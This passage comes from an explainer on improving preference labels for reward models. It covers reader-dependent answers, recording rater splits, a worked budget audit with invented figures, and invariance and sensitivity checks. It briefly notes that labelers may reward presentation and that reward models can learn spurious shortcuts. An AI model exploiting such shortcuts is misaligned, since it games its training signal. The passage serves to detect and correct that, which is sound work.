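This remedy fails if the two labels aren't separate. A developer can test this by adding headings to an answer without changing its content. If its factual rating rises, the labeler is still judging presentation. *RewardExplainer* (2026) applies a similar test to reward models. It adds a feature to one answer, removes it from another, and accepts the feature as an explanation only if the score moves in the expected direction both times.

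### Recruiting readers and recording splits

When no statute, guideline or unit test can settle a question, such as what to give as a wedding present in Romania or how deeply to explain a stack trace to a beginner, a developer needs labels from people in the group concerned. Detecting even a large difference between two groups' preferences takes about 20 people from each, which costs $40 per pair of responses at a dollar a label. Recruiting is therefore best kept for a small set of pairs that the developer then uses to check cheaper labels.

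An AI labeler playing a member of the group can't replace that check. For example, models told to play American medical professionals gave very different answers from the professionals themselves. Human panels can also mislead if everyone on them comes from one crowd-work site or one city.

If people in the same group still disagree after reading the same context, no single winning answer represents them. The developer can store the counts instead, for example that 16 of 20 beginners and 8 of 20 daily users prefer the steps. Prompts about disputed borders may also need counts, along with a record of the standard each labeler applied.

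The evidence for recording splits is mostly indirect. Zhang, Knox and Choi come close to direct evidence, since they keep every annotator's interpretation and count how many each response satisfies, instead of first reducing the interpretations to a majority answer. A 60–40 split is of little use without the groups, and so is a split among only three labels.

### A batch audit with invented numbers

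Suppose a developer has 10,000 preference pairs whose prompts are marked objective, and $5,000 to improve the labels. The developer draws 100 pairs at random and asks knowledgeable people which response in each pair is better for readers from different countries and with different levels of expertise. In 22 of the pairs, the better response depends on the reader.

The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the true share, where p̂ is 0.22, n is 100 and z is 1.96:

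$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The interval runs from about 15% to 31%, so the better answer probably depends on the reader in between 1,500 and 3,100 of the batch's pairs. That estimate is precise enough to justify action, but it can't be used to identify which pairs they are.

An AI labeler can search for pairs whose better answer changes with the reader. Judging all 10,000 pairs for two kinds of reader, in both answer orders, takes 40,000 labels, or $400 at one cent each. If the labeler is as accurate as the one in the country-swap example, it will catch 82% of the real changes and wrongly flag 18% of the other pairs. With 2,200 real changes, that means about 1,800 correct flags and 1,400 false ones.

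The developer now has 3,200 flagged pairs and $4,600. The table divides the flags in the same proportions as the 22 changes in the sample.

| What changes the winner | In the sample | Flagged in the batch | Treatment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, tax or medical guidelines | 8 | 1,160 | A specialist checks both answers, at $3 a pair | $3,480 |
| Date order, voltage and similar facts | 5 | 730 | A test or lookup for each convention, at 10 cents | $73 |
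| Reader's expertise | 6 | 870 | AI labels with the reader described; 40 people check 25 of the pairs | $1,000 |
| Local custom | 3 | 440 | Leave out of training for now | $0 |

The total, including the search, is $4,953. Specialists get most of the money because a wrong deadline or prescription can do lasting harm, while an explanation at the wrong level mostly wastes time. Tests and lookups are cheap enough that they don't need rationing. For prompts that depend on the reader's expertise, the AI labeler has already judged each pair for a beginner and for an expert, so the money pays to check whether real beginners and experts agree with its judgments. If they don't, the developer should discard those labels too.

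Checking customs with five residents from each of two countries would cost $10 a pair, or $4,400 for an estimated 440 pairs, which is nearly the whole budget. Leaving these pairs out loses some training data but avoids teaching the model one country's habits. The estimate is also uncertain, since three cases in 100 are compatible with a true share anywhere from 1% to 8.5%.

The plan has to work even if the estimate is wrong. If the true share of changes is 31%, the search will flag about 3,800 pairs and the specialists' bill will rise to about $4,100. The developer could then afford to have people check only nine of the expertise pairs. It is safer to start with the legal and medical flags that would do most harm if wrong, and stop when the money runs out, than to spread the specialists' time across everything. The search will also have missed about 400 real changes, so the developer should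 draw a second random sample from the unflagged pairs.

### Signs that the work is done

Every relabeled pair should include the context that its label depends on. This is the country for the socket question, the country and year for a guideline, and the reader's experience for a stack trace. A record is complete if someone who has never seen the project can tell from it which reader the winning answer suits.

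The winner should then stay the same when irrelevant details change. To test this, the developer can replace Priya with Emily, reverse the order of the answers or add a polite greeting, while keeping the stated country the same. Some verdicts will change even when the prompt is identical, so the developer should first measure how often that happens and compare it with the rate of change after the edits. Even if no verdict changes in 100 trials, the true rate of change could still be about 3%.

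A labeler that always chooses "120 volts" is perfectly stable, so the developer also needs to check that the preferred response changes when it should. It should change when India replaces the United States in the socket question, when a patient's age crosses a guideline's threshold, or when a file's dates turn out to be written day first. The developer should test these changes on pairs not used during relabeling, with people who know which response should win in each version.

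The trained reward model also needs both tests, because it may have learned to prefer any answer that mentions India whenever the prompt does, even if the question is 17 + 25.
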